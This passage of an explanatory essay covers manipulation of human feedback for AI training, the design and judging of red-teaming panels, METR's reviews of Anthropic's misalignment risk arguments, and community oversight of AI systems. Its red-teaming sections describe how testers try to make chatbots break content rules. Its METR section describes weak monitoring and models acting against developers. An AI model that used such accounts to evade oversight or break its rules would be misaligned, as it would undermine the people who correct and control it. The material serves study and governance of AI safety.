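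Wojtowicz and colleagues found that such cases didn't dominate in four sets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. The strategyproof approach lost only a limited share of the best achievable benefit. They computed these results from weights fitted to people's choices and didn't test whether anyone would lie. Even so, the results suggest that the 1/k limit is a poor guide to how much benefit a strategyproof approach usually loses.

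### Paying raters to be honest

Other methods try to give raters an incentive to report honestly. The bonuses for careful work described earlier don't help much, because a strategic rater may read very carefully and still misreport.

One approach is to charge raters for the harm their reports do to others. In the first example about detail and warmth, the first rater gained 0.25 by lying, and the second rater lost 0.5. If the first rater has to pay 0.5, lying is no longer worthwhile. Economists call this a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, and several research teams have adapted it to RLHF.

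Using payments to discourage misreporting requires a way to express the benefit of an answer in money, which is hard for an answer about religion or grief. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A company with a lot at stake might also be able to pay for the result it wants without lying, because it really would value that result more, in money, than anyone else does.

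Hao and Duan (2024) avoid payments in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* by giving more influence to raters with a good record. Each rater states how likely it is that one answer is better than another. The developer later learns which answer customers preferred, then multiplies the rater's influence by

1 − α × (average squared error)

where α controls how quickly influence falls. Squared error rewards people for stating what they really believe. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that A is better. If they say 70%, their expected squared error is 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, it is 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, as in one of Hao and Duan's simulations, the formula they recommend sets α at about 0.12. An honest rater would then end up with about three times as much influence as someone who held the same beliefs but always exaggerated.

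They also proved that the average loss compared with following the best rater shrinks towards zero over time. Taking the mean or the median doesn't achieve this in their model. The median even encourages lying, because raters in this model want their own report to be chosen, whatever its value, whereas raters in the caution example wanted the result to be close to their ideal.

The method depends on finding out later which answer was better, but customers, like raters, may prefer flattery. It also rewards raters for predicting what customers will prefer, so someone who accurately reports an unusual preference loses influence if most customers don't share it. A manipulator could build up influence with honest forecasts on ordinary questions, then use it on the one subject they care about.

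Hao and Duan tested the method on randomly generated preferences rather than preferences collected from people. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends this line of work to crowd workers who might misreport their preferences to gain influence or pay.

If the developer never finds out which answer was better, it can use peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their reports relate to other people's. Paying raters simply for agreeing rewards conformity, so peer prediction uses more complicated comparisons. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts it to choices between two answers. If a rater prefers A to B, B may be weak and A strong. A second rater comparing C with B is then more likely to prefer C, while a third comparing C with A is less likely to. The first rater earns money when the second prefers C and loses it when the third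 does. This works if preferences are reasonably transitive, meaning people who prefer A to B and B to C usually prefer A to C.

Honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction, so no one gains by lying if everyone else is honest. In some versions, though, raters earn more in other equilibria. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that earned them more, and told the truth less often than people with no incentive to be honest. In newer versions, including the one in *Carrot and Stick*, raters earn the most in the honest equilibrium. But a rater who cares more about the finished model than about the fee might still misreport, accepting lower pay to influence the model.

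### Do people misreport when they could?

These results show when lying would benefit raters, but they don't show that raters do it. The two raters who lie in the Borda table need to know that A is the main rival to B, that C has no chance, and roughly how the developer combines the labels. A paid rater usually sees one comparison at a time and none of the other raters' choices.

Voting experiments suggest that not knowing how others have rated helps protect against strategic misreporting. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, had people vote in laboratory Borda elections. Surprisingly few voted strategically, even when they knew more than others did about the other voters' preferences. The rate rose significantly when they also knew how the others had voted.

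People also exaggerate more when it's easy to see how. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) asked participants to propose how to divide a budget between projects. Theory predicts extreme proposals when the final budget is the mean of all the proposals, and participants made them when the best strategy was easy to identify. Results under a version of the median were mixed.

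The median may not guarantee honesty in practice, partly because false reports can also be stable. Rollmann points out in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median has many equilibria, some of them bad for everyone. If all three raters in the caution example reported 0.9, the median would be 0.9 and no rater could change it alone, even though all three would prefer 0.6.

A single paid rater also has little influence over a large dataset. Someone who labels 1,000 of a million comparisons supplies 0.1% of the data, and about the same share on every subject if comparisons are assigned at random. The share is much larger in specialised work. If only five people label answers in a particular language, each supplies about a fifth of the labels.

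People sometimes act differently when they think they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, each of the five experiments had about 200 to 300 participants, who played for between $1 and $6. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when it cost them money. The change persisted after they learned that their choices were no longer used for training.

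These participants may have sincerely wanted AI to be fair, so they weren't necessarily misreporting their preferences. But they wanted to influence a system enough to give up money, and strategic raters need the same motive. The sums were small, and teaching fairness is a more respectable aim than promoting a party or product. In the earlier survey by Epstein and colleagues, telling people that Facebook would use their trust ratings barely changed how well they separated reliable news sites from unreliable ones.

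Users have more reason to be strategic when they can see their feedback change what they are shown. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) used a laboratory experiment and a survey to study how people behave towards algorithms that recommend content. Participants adapted their choices when they thought it would improve their recommendations. About 47% clearly reported doing this on platforms they used, 28% said they didn't, and the other answers were ambiguous. Some wanted to help the algorithm, and others wanted to hide things from it. Users could treat feedback to an AI assistant similarly if it visibly changes the answers they later receive, but most ratings for a shared model have no such effect.

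Open feedback gives organised groups the most opportunity to manipulate a shared model. Campaigners can tell each other what to vote for, choose which answers to rate and sometimes see the results. The influencers who asked followers to vote against Community Notes only had to tell them which way to vote and didn't need to understand the algorithm.

A strategyproof rule offers little protection against someone with several accounts. In the caution example, the first rater could open two more accounts and report their true preference, 0.2, from each. The reports would then be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the median would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

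Checking the quality of users' ratings might not catch deliberate misreporting. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This could filter out careless users, but would probably miss a campaigner who misreports their preferences only on their own cause.

### Opinions made up on the spot

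Some labels that look strategic may come from people who had no settled preference to misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that this is common. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found only weak correlations on several issues. Many people seemed to answer without having a real opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so changing the wording can change their answer.

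Ghafouri and colleagues found raters in AI datasets who gave different scores to the same item or to reworded versions of it. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a dataset about harmful prompts, one rater gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score of 100, but gave a reworded version 0.

The researchers looked at 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. They then classified 44 cases in which the exchanges were exactly the same, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences and four to be errors such as misreading. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled preference. These cases were chosen because the scores differed, so the proportions don't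 show what share of all labels is meaningless.

The earlier finding that dropping inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels is harder to interpret than it appears. It comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which raters in the United States scored how harmful prompts were rather than choosing between answers. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of prompts. This measure could make a rater who carefully separates mild prompts about self-harm from serious ones look inconsistent.

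The more consistent half of raters also scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the ratings stricter as well as less noisy. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The choice of raters therefore affects the labels, but these results don't show which half was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

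Unstable preferences explain many odd labels from paid raters more simply than strategic misreporting does, since these raters have little to gain by lying about a reply to "Hello". A developer could test for each by repeating some comparisons later or in different words, and by randomly choosing which batches to use for training and telling raters which those are. A strategic rater should favour the same side whenever the subject comes up, but less so in batches that won't be used. A rater without a settled preference should change their answer when a comparison is repeated, whether or not the batch will be used. A sincere partisan should favour the same side equally in both kinds of batch.

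If many raters have no settled preference, strategyproof methods are less useful, because they are designed to elicit true weights that those raters don't have. Such raters also create near-ties, where a small group with a clear goal has the most power. If 90% of raters choose at random and 10% always choose B, B gets 55% of the votes, and training with λ = 0.1 turns that into odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of B.

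A "no preference" button would let indifferent raters stop guessing, but its effect depends on how the developer treats those answers. If the developer counts each one as half a vote for each side, B still gets 55%. If the developer discards them, the organised 10% cast all the remaining votes.

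## Who should sit on a red-teaming panel?

Red teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour, benefits from the same persistence that can let a small group with a clear goal distort a vote. One real example is enough to prove that a fault exists, and people with a personal reason to keep looking may be the ones who find it, though they may also be too quick to believe they have.

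Red teaming involves choosing what to test, producing the test conversations, judging whether harm occurred, and deciding what to do about it. A stake in the outcome can make a panelist better at one of these jobs and worse at another.

| Job | A stake that may help | A stake that may distort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Users who have suffered from a fault want someone to look for it | Staff close to a release date may avoid tests the model would fail |
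| Producing conversations | Members of a targeted group know which insults and stereotypes are in use | Testers paid per finding may repeat whatever fault is easiest to trigger |
| Judging harm | Group members may recognise harm that others miss | Testers paid per finding may overstate severity, and reviewers who need the developer's goodwill may understate it |
| Deciding what follows | People who would live with the harm will press for a repair | Managers who gain from a release may call the harm acceptable |

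Researchers have measured only a few of these effects, mostly in the judging.

### Who chooses the tests?

Few red-teaming reports describe the people who took part, but *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) does. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, trying to make it break rules in its content policy. Testers recorded whether they thought the chatbot had broken a rule, and other people then judged each conversation separately. Most of the 286 people who judged conversations had also worked as testers.

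Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind wrote each tester's instructions by randomly filling in a template. The instructions named a rule and, for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a racial or gender group to focus on. This spread the tests fairly evenly across groups, except for groups from which they couldn't recruit enough people, such as Asian and Hispanic men.

Weidinger and colleagues also sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources into 20 topics. The table combines three of those topics into one column on bias and hate.

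| Source | Bias or hate towards a group | Advice and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 51% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's red team, 2022 | 15% | 0.5% |
| Public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, 2023 | 7% | 0.4% |
| Conversations that ordinary users flagged | 6% | 30% |

STAR's testers concentrated on bias because their instructions required it. The other two red teams had more freedom but also concentrated on a few subjects, criminal uses at Anthropic and passwords and personal data at DEF CON. None of the three spent much time on the subject that users complained about most. This gap shows how much a test's focus can differ from users' concerns when no one on the panel has the job of representing them. It doesn't prove that the red teams missed serious harm, since users may flag an answer just because it is useless.

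### Do group members find more?

To see whether people are better at exposing harm to their own group, the researchers gave half of the tests about each group to its members and half to outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break at least one rule in 41% of their conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders. For the particular rule in the instructions, the rates were 26% and 29%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

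That is weak support for the idea that only group members can do this work. But the experiment counted how often testers succeeded, and a panel may care more about whether they found something new. By this measure, ten conversations that expose the same well-known stereotype count for more than one that exposes an insult nobody else had thought to look for. The instructions also told everyone which group and rule to test, which may have removed much of the advantage of knowing where to look. Group members may therefore matter more for choosing tests than for carrying them out, though nobody has compared the two.

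### Who should judge?

The evidence for including group members as judges is stronger. In STAR, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't" and explained their ratings. If the conversation concerned a particular group, the judges normally belonged to it. Medical professionals judged conversations about health, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

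For comparison, the researchers also gave some of the conversations about groups to outsiders.

| Rule | Group members who said the chatbot broke it | Outsiders who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 40–41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both rules combined | 45% | 38–39% |

The difference on stereotypes is the only one that could easily be due to chance. The combined rate for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text but 38% and 39% in its tables. Even the table figures are lower than the rates for the two rules separately, which suggests a small error. The result for hate speech alone is therefore a safer guide.

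Written explanations help show why the two groups differed. Group members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often accepted a disclaimer or partial refusal as enough. Outsiders were sometimes stricter, particularly when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the tester had written. This looks more like a difference in what people notice than a general tendency for group members to call everything harmful.

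Like most studies of rater identity, the comparison still doesn't separate knowledge from values or self-protection. Only 17% of the conversations about groups had both matched and unmatched judges, so the comparison is largely between different conversations. The instructions also told matched judges that their lived experience made them best suited to evaluate harm to their group, which may have led some to look harder for it.

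Professional expertise raises the same question, which remains open because STAR didn't compare the doctors' and fact-checkers' ratings with those of ordinary people. In the DICES data, safety experts were stricter than the crowd, but they had also helped set the standard. A pharmacist's rating of the severity of a wrong drug dose should count for more than a patient's, though the patient may be a better judge of how likely people are to follow the advice.

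### Judging the finder's own work

In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, the person who attacked the model also rated how successful the attack had been. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three other people rate 500 random attacks on each of two models. Agreement among the four raters was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

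That result shows how subjective success can be, but a single figure for all four raters can't show whether people overrated their own attacks. STAR's judges had a higher agreement score, 0.50, but STAR used a different statistic and different rules, so the scores don't show that its procedure was better.

Automated judging hasn't removed the uncertainty. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that many take their definition of success from an earlier dataset or classifier without stating it. It also compares eight automated evaluators on identical answers. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked safer. The experiment covered only two models and one set of English prompts, but a tester or developer with a stake in the result could influence it without falsifying anything if they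 could choose the evaluator afterwards.

STAR handled disagreement through arbitration. If two judges' ratings were at least two steps apart on the scale, a third judge read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. Most arbitrators weighed points from each side rather than backing one. STAR kept all three ratings.

The two-step rule misses some opposite verdicts. If one judge chooses "probably broke the rule" and another "probably didn't", they are only one step apart, so no arbitrator will see the conversation. Arbitrators also had to match the targeted group, so arbitration wouldn't correct a bias that the whole group shared. The researchers didn't test whether arbitration made the verdicts more accurate, and for many of these judgments it's hard to say what accuracy would mean.

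### What paying per finding does

STAR paid people for their time, at or above a living wage, so that they had no reason to rush. A developer could instead pay for each fault a tester finds. This rewards effort and skill, but also volume, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding easily identifiable harms can make testers cluster around them. There seems to be no published experiment comparing the two kinds of pay in AI red teaming, so we have to compare them by reasoning.

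Suppose a tester submits 100 conversations, and ten contain real harm. If the tester decides what counts as harm, they can claim payment for all 100. If separate judges recognise 90% of the real harms and wrongly accept 10% of the rest, they will approve nine real findings and nine false ones.

Now suppose the tester adds 400 harmless conversations, hoping that a few get through. The judges wrongly approve 40 of them, so 49 of the 58 payments are now for false findings. Separating finders from judges has limited the exaggeration, but the tester still gains by submitting many weak cases.

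Requiring two judges to approve each finding would cut the total to about eight real findings and five false ones, if the judges make mistakes independently. Paying by the hour removes the reward for flooding, but it gives testers less reason to pursue faults that are hard to find. A developer could pay by the hour, add a bonus for new kinds of fault, and have people other than the tester decide what is new.

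### Testers who need the developer

Judges can have a stake in finding either less harm or more. Employees on an in-house red team know the system best and can test it long before release, but their pay, and sometimes the value of their shares, may depend on the product's success. Some will instead have a stake in finding more harm, because red teamers who never find any look unnecessary.

Contractors want further contracts, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from telling anyone else if the developer ignores their findings. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in people the developer would not have hired. But the developer usually decides which flaws are in scope and which reports earn money, so bounty hunters have a reason to exaggerate those flaws and ignore others. These are inferences from the testers' incentives and don't show how often testers act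 on those incentives.

Researchers can test a public product without the developer's approval, but they may lose their accounts or face legal action. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take action against people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass reports to other companies that might have the same problem. Protecting good-faith testers in this way would weaken the developer's hold over them, but it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models or internal records, which only the developer can provide.

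### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, depends on developers for this kind of access. In October 2026, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go on and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

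The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. However, they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more damage, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Based on these, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

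METR has worked under several sets of terms.

| METR publication in 2026 | What METR could see | What developers could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Report on risks across several companies, February to March | Information the companies shared | No right to approve it |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact any part |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |

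The terms in the top row come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The November terms followed Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which promised a METR team access similar to an employee's and said METR would publish its results. It also said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

The extra access seems to have mattered. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying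 it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it described the missing evidence in general terms.

Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgment as its access improves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards, because the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against rules that other accountants know, but an evaluator of this kind of risk has to interpret the evidence, and others can't challenge that interpretation without seeing the evidence themselves.

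Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

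Money is a less obvious problem. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. AI companies have given METR access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. A well-funded evaluator can buy tokens, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

METR's willingness to publish criticism counts against the simplest version of this worry. METR said in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, though later evidence led it to agree. But published criticism can't show what METR would have written if it hadn't needed to be invited back, or how Anthropic would respond to a much more damaging finding.

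A developer's power to veto a report can matter even if it is never used, because reviewers may soften a draft to avoid a veto. If a developer did veto a report, the public might never know. Suppose reviewers write 100 reports, 40 of them critical, and developers block half of the critical ones. Readers then see 80 reports, of which only 25% are critical. Announcing each review before it starts would let readers see which reports are missing.

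A fairer test of dependence would give the same private evidence to two teams. The developer would choose one, and someone else would assign and pay the other, as in Gujarat's reformed audit system. AI risk findings can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as chimney emissions can, but a consistent gap between the two teams would still be informative.

### A sample panel

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot for job seekers in a country with a Roma minority. It wants to know whether the chatbot gives Roma applicants worse or demeaning advice, and it has a budget for 300 test conversations.

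| Job | Who does it | Main safeguard | Basis for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Two of the developer's staff, two Roma job seekers, an employment lawyer and someone who handles user complaints | Each controls 50 tests, which the others can't remove | Reasoning, prompted by the gap between red-team topics and user complaints |
| Producing conversations | Six Roma and six other testers | Hourly pay, and no part in the judging | Reasoning; STAR paid by time but had no other group to compare |
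| Judging harm | Six Roma and six other judges | Two from each group rate every conversation, without knowing who produced it | STAR shows that the mix affects verdicts on hate speech, but not which mix is right |
| Deciding what follows | The developer's release manager and an outside chair | A written reply to every finding the judges uphold | Reasoning |

An independent fund pays both the testers and the judges, and it assigns the conversations at random. The best evidence for this arrangement comes from factory audits in Gujarat.

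STAR gives a rough idea of the time required. Its participants spent 1,614 hours producing conversations and 1,622 hours judging them, or nearly 12 minutes per conversation for each task. At that rate, the 12 testers would need about five hours each. Using four judges per conversation instead of two would double the judging time, to about ten hours for each of the 12 judges.

In one test, an applicant asks for help with a CV, and the chatbot suggests leaving out their home district. The two Roma judges say the suggestion definitely or probably broke the rule against discrimination. They explain that employers know the district as a Roma settlement, so the chatbot is telling the applicant to hide their ethnicity. The other two judges see ordinary advice about saving space and say it didn't break the rule.

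After the panel records these ratings, the two outsiders read the explanations with the writers' names removed and rate the conversation again. One changes their rating to "probably broke the rule". The other now understands the point but still thinks an applicant facing prejudiced employers might want this advice. The change suggests the first outsider had lacked some knowledge, although they may just have deferred to people they thought knew better. The remaining disagreement is about values, and more explanation may not settle it.

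The panel can also check for self-protection by replacing the district with one associated with another minority and asking people from neither group to rate both versions.

The panel records all the ratings, the reasons for them and the outsider's dissent, rather than a single verdict. Its register of interests records that one Roma judge works for a charity that campaigns against discrimination in hiring, another judge owns a recruitment agency, and the developer's staff own shares in the company. Recording these interests doesn't correct for them, and advisers who disclosed how they were paid gave more biased advice. But the register lets the chair recalculate the results without a particular judge and see which findings depend on that person.

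The release manager can decide that a finding isn't serious enough to delay the release, but can't change the ratings or delete the dissent. The outside chair publishes how many findings the judges upheld, how many the developer fixed and why it left the others, leaving out details that would help someone misuse the chatbot. Neither the chair nor the judges can stop the release, so unless a contract or a law gives the panel's findings some force, it has the same weakness that Gyges sees in METR.

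## Can affected communities oversee AI systems fairly?

The panel in that example could judge a chatbot but not write its rules. Suppose a city goes further and wants its 10,000 tenants to oversee an AI system that decides which of their repair requests to deal with first. The tenants know which faults make a home unbearable, but each of them also gains if the system favours the kind of fault they have in their own home.

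Two old principles conflict on whether affected communities should oversee AI systems. The first is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, and the second is that no one should be a judge in their own case. The law code of the Roman emperor Justinian contains both the first (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*) and the second (Vermeule, 2012, *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*).

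### Who is affected, and how much?

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern statement of the first principle, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He also saw that this could extend voting rights across borders. A Latin American friend told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

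In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone a decision might affect should have a vote on it, through representatives. In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he argues that voting by territory made sense only while the people who affected each other most lived close together. Territory is an even poorer guide to who is affected by an AI model that people use in a hundred countries.

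One question is whether people who are affected more should have more votes. Goodin defends one vote each for bodies that decide many different matters, because someone with little at stake in one decision will probably have more at stake in another. That defence is weaker for single-purpose bodies, such as a water board or the tenants' body. A tenant with a leaking ceiling has more at stake in nearly everything the tenants' body does than a tenant in a new flat.

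The city could give votes in proportion to stakes, but Goodin warns that asking people how much they have at stake invites them to exaggerate. The city would need an independent measure, such as its own inspection records. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss this kind of weighting and an alternative that gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they like. Under the alternative, nobody gains by overstating their total stake, but a tenant whose home has five serious faults gets no more power than one whose home has none.

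The principle can also exclude people. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* makes this objection and adds that if the right to take part rests on people's interests, it isn't obvious that everyone should have an equal right. A retired plumber who no longer rents from the city might know more about its pipes than anyone, yet have no claim to a vote. Taxpayers who pay for the repairs do have a claim, and their interests may conflict with the tenants'.

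### When judging your own case is acceptable

The second principle began as a rule about courts, but James Madison, who helped write the US constitution, applied it to lawmaking too. He argued that many laws in effect settle disputes between large groups of citizens, and that lawmakers belong to those groups. If he was right, the tenants can't fairly set the order of repairs, and neither can the city, which saves money whenever a repair is delayed.

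The legal scholar Vermeule thinks the principle that no one should judge their own case is a half-truth. In some cases nobody impartial is available, so excluding one interested party only gives the decision to another. American courts have a rule for this situation, which *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) sums up with a phrase from a 1976 judgment: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." Judges may hear a case when virtually every available judge would have the same interest in it.

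In other cases an impartial judge exists, but choosing one would mean giving up too much else. Vermeule lists expertise, independence and motivation among the things an institution can lose by insisting on impartiality. Tenants from another city would have nothing to gain from the order of repairs. But they wouldn't know that one building's lift is the only way out for its older residents, and they might not read the papers closely.

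So it isn't enough to object that tenants have a stake. Vermeule would ask whether the conflict can be avoided and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. His examples are mostly legislatures, courts and government agencies, which answer to voters or to each other. A private AI developer faces fewer of these checks, which weakens the case for letting it judge its own conduct.

### Choosing a rule without knowing who gains

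Both principles could be satisfied if the people affected chose the rules without knowing how the rules would affect them. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their future position in it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to rules for an AI assistant, in five studies with 2,508 participants.

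Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees and earned a bonus for each tree. The other three members were computer-controlled, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Each member got a field at random, with either many trees or few. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had the richest fields. Some participants, picked at random, learned which field they had before making this choice, and the rest learned it only afterwards.

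| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested in a video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules had neutral labels | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

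An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the informed participants chose to help the worst-off, about 72% of those behind the veil would too. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. The first study's estimate of 9.3 has a wide enough interval to be compatible with them.

Study 5 found no significant effect of the veil of ignorance when participants saw bar charts of the results and the rules were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words before they reason morally about a rule. Another possibility is that participants who read the phrase "most disadvantaged" could tell which answer looked decent. The study was also small, with 235 people, so its result doesn't show that the veil had no effect.

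After the harvest, participants were randomly given a new field and said which rule they would choose for another round. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the biggest total harvest and would now lose by it, the rates were similar, at 29% for those behind the veil and 33% for those who had known their position.

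The veil may do less to commit people to a fair rule than the 66% suggests. Participants who knew they had a poor field could choose to help the worst-off purely for the bonus, then switch for the same reason when they moved to a rich one. Participants behind the veil didn't have that motive, so more of those who chose this rule probably believed in it from the start. Some of the gap between the groups would then come from this difference in who chose the rule.

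Participants' explanations support the idea that fairness influenced their choices. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about half of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons. Study 1 also offered a harvest bonus of at most £1.50, much less than a tenant stands to gain from a dry bedroom.

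### What a real community can be kept from knowing

The researchers could hide people's positions because they had invented those positions a few minutes earlier, but tenants already know where they live. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) accept that nobody can stand behind Rawls's veil of ignorance in practice, and instead examine what institutions gain by withholding particular facts.

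Orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen have hired a larger proportion of women. American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record from influencing the verdict but consider it in sentencing. Both methods let decision-makers know who they themselves are and hide one fact about the case from them, only while that fact could do harm.

The tenants' body could do something similar. When it checks whether the system ranked a request correctly, it could see the fault and the household's needs but not the address. It could also exchange cases with tenants in another city, so that people who understand damp judge it in other people's homes. And it could fix the order of priorities for ten years, because few tenants know whose boiler will fail several years from now. Fixing the order in advance would recreate a little of the veil of ignorance, although a tenant who uses a wheelchair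 already knows how much the lifts will matter.

Hidden information can still affect a judgment through other details linked to it. Hertwig and colleagues describe an algorithm that chose patients for extra care without using their race. It used past healthcare costs to measure illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. Similarly, a tenant who reads about a flooded basement may work out which building is involved if only one has basement flats.

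Blinding can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores gender makes women look more dangerous than they are and can keep more of them in jail before trial. Removing any mention of disability from a repair request would hide why a broken lift is urgent. Hertwig and colleagues recommend examining an algorithm's results with and without the hidden information, and a tenants' body could test its own verdicts the same way.

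### Polis and group-informed consensus

Another approach is to let people vote from their own positions, then look for rules that people in different positions accept. Polis, an open-source website for public consultations, does this. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), some of whom helped build the site, report in *Polis* that local and national bodies have used it in decisions and that it has directly affected legislation.

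The software starts with a table of votes, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, uses them to place everyone on a flat map, and sorts people who are close together into opinion groups. Like the Community Notes algorithm, it needs only the votes, not information about which side anyone is on.

Its measure of agreement, group-informed consensus, is a product:

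consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × ...

and so on for every group. Suppose 80% of the tenants who take part fall into one group and 20% into another.

| | Statement one | Statement two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the larger group | 90% | 65% |
| Agreement in the smaller group | 20% | 60% |
| Agreement overall | 76% | 64% |
| Group-informed consensus | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 |

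Statement one wins a simple vote, but statement two has the higher product because the formula doesn't include group size and strong opposition in any group pulls the product towards zero.

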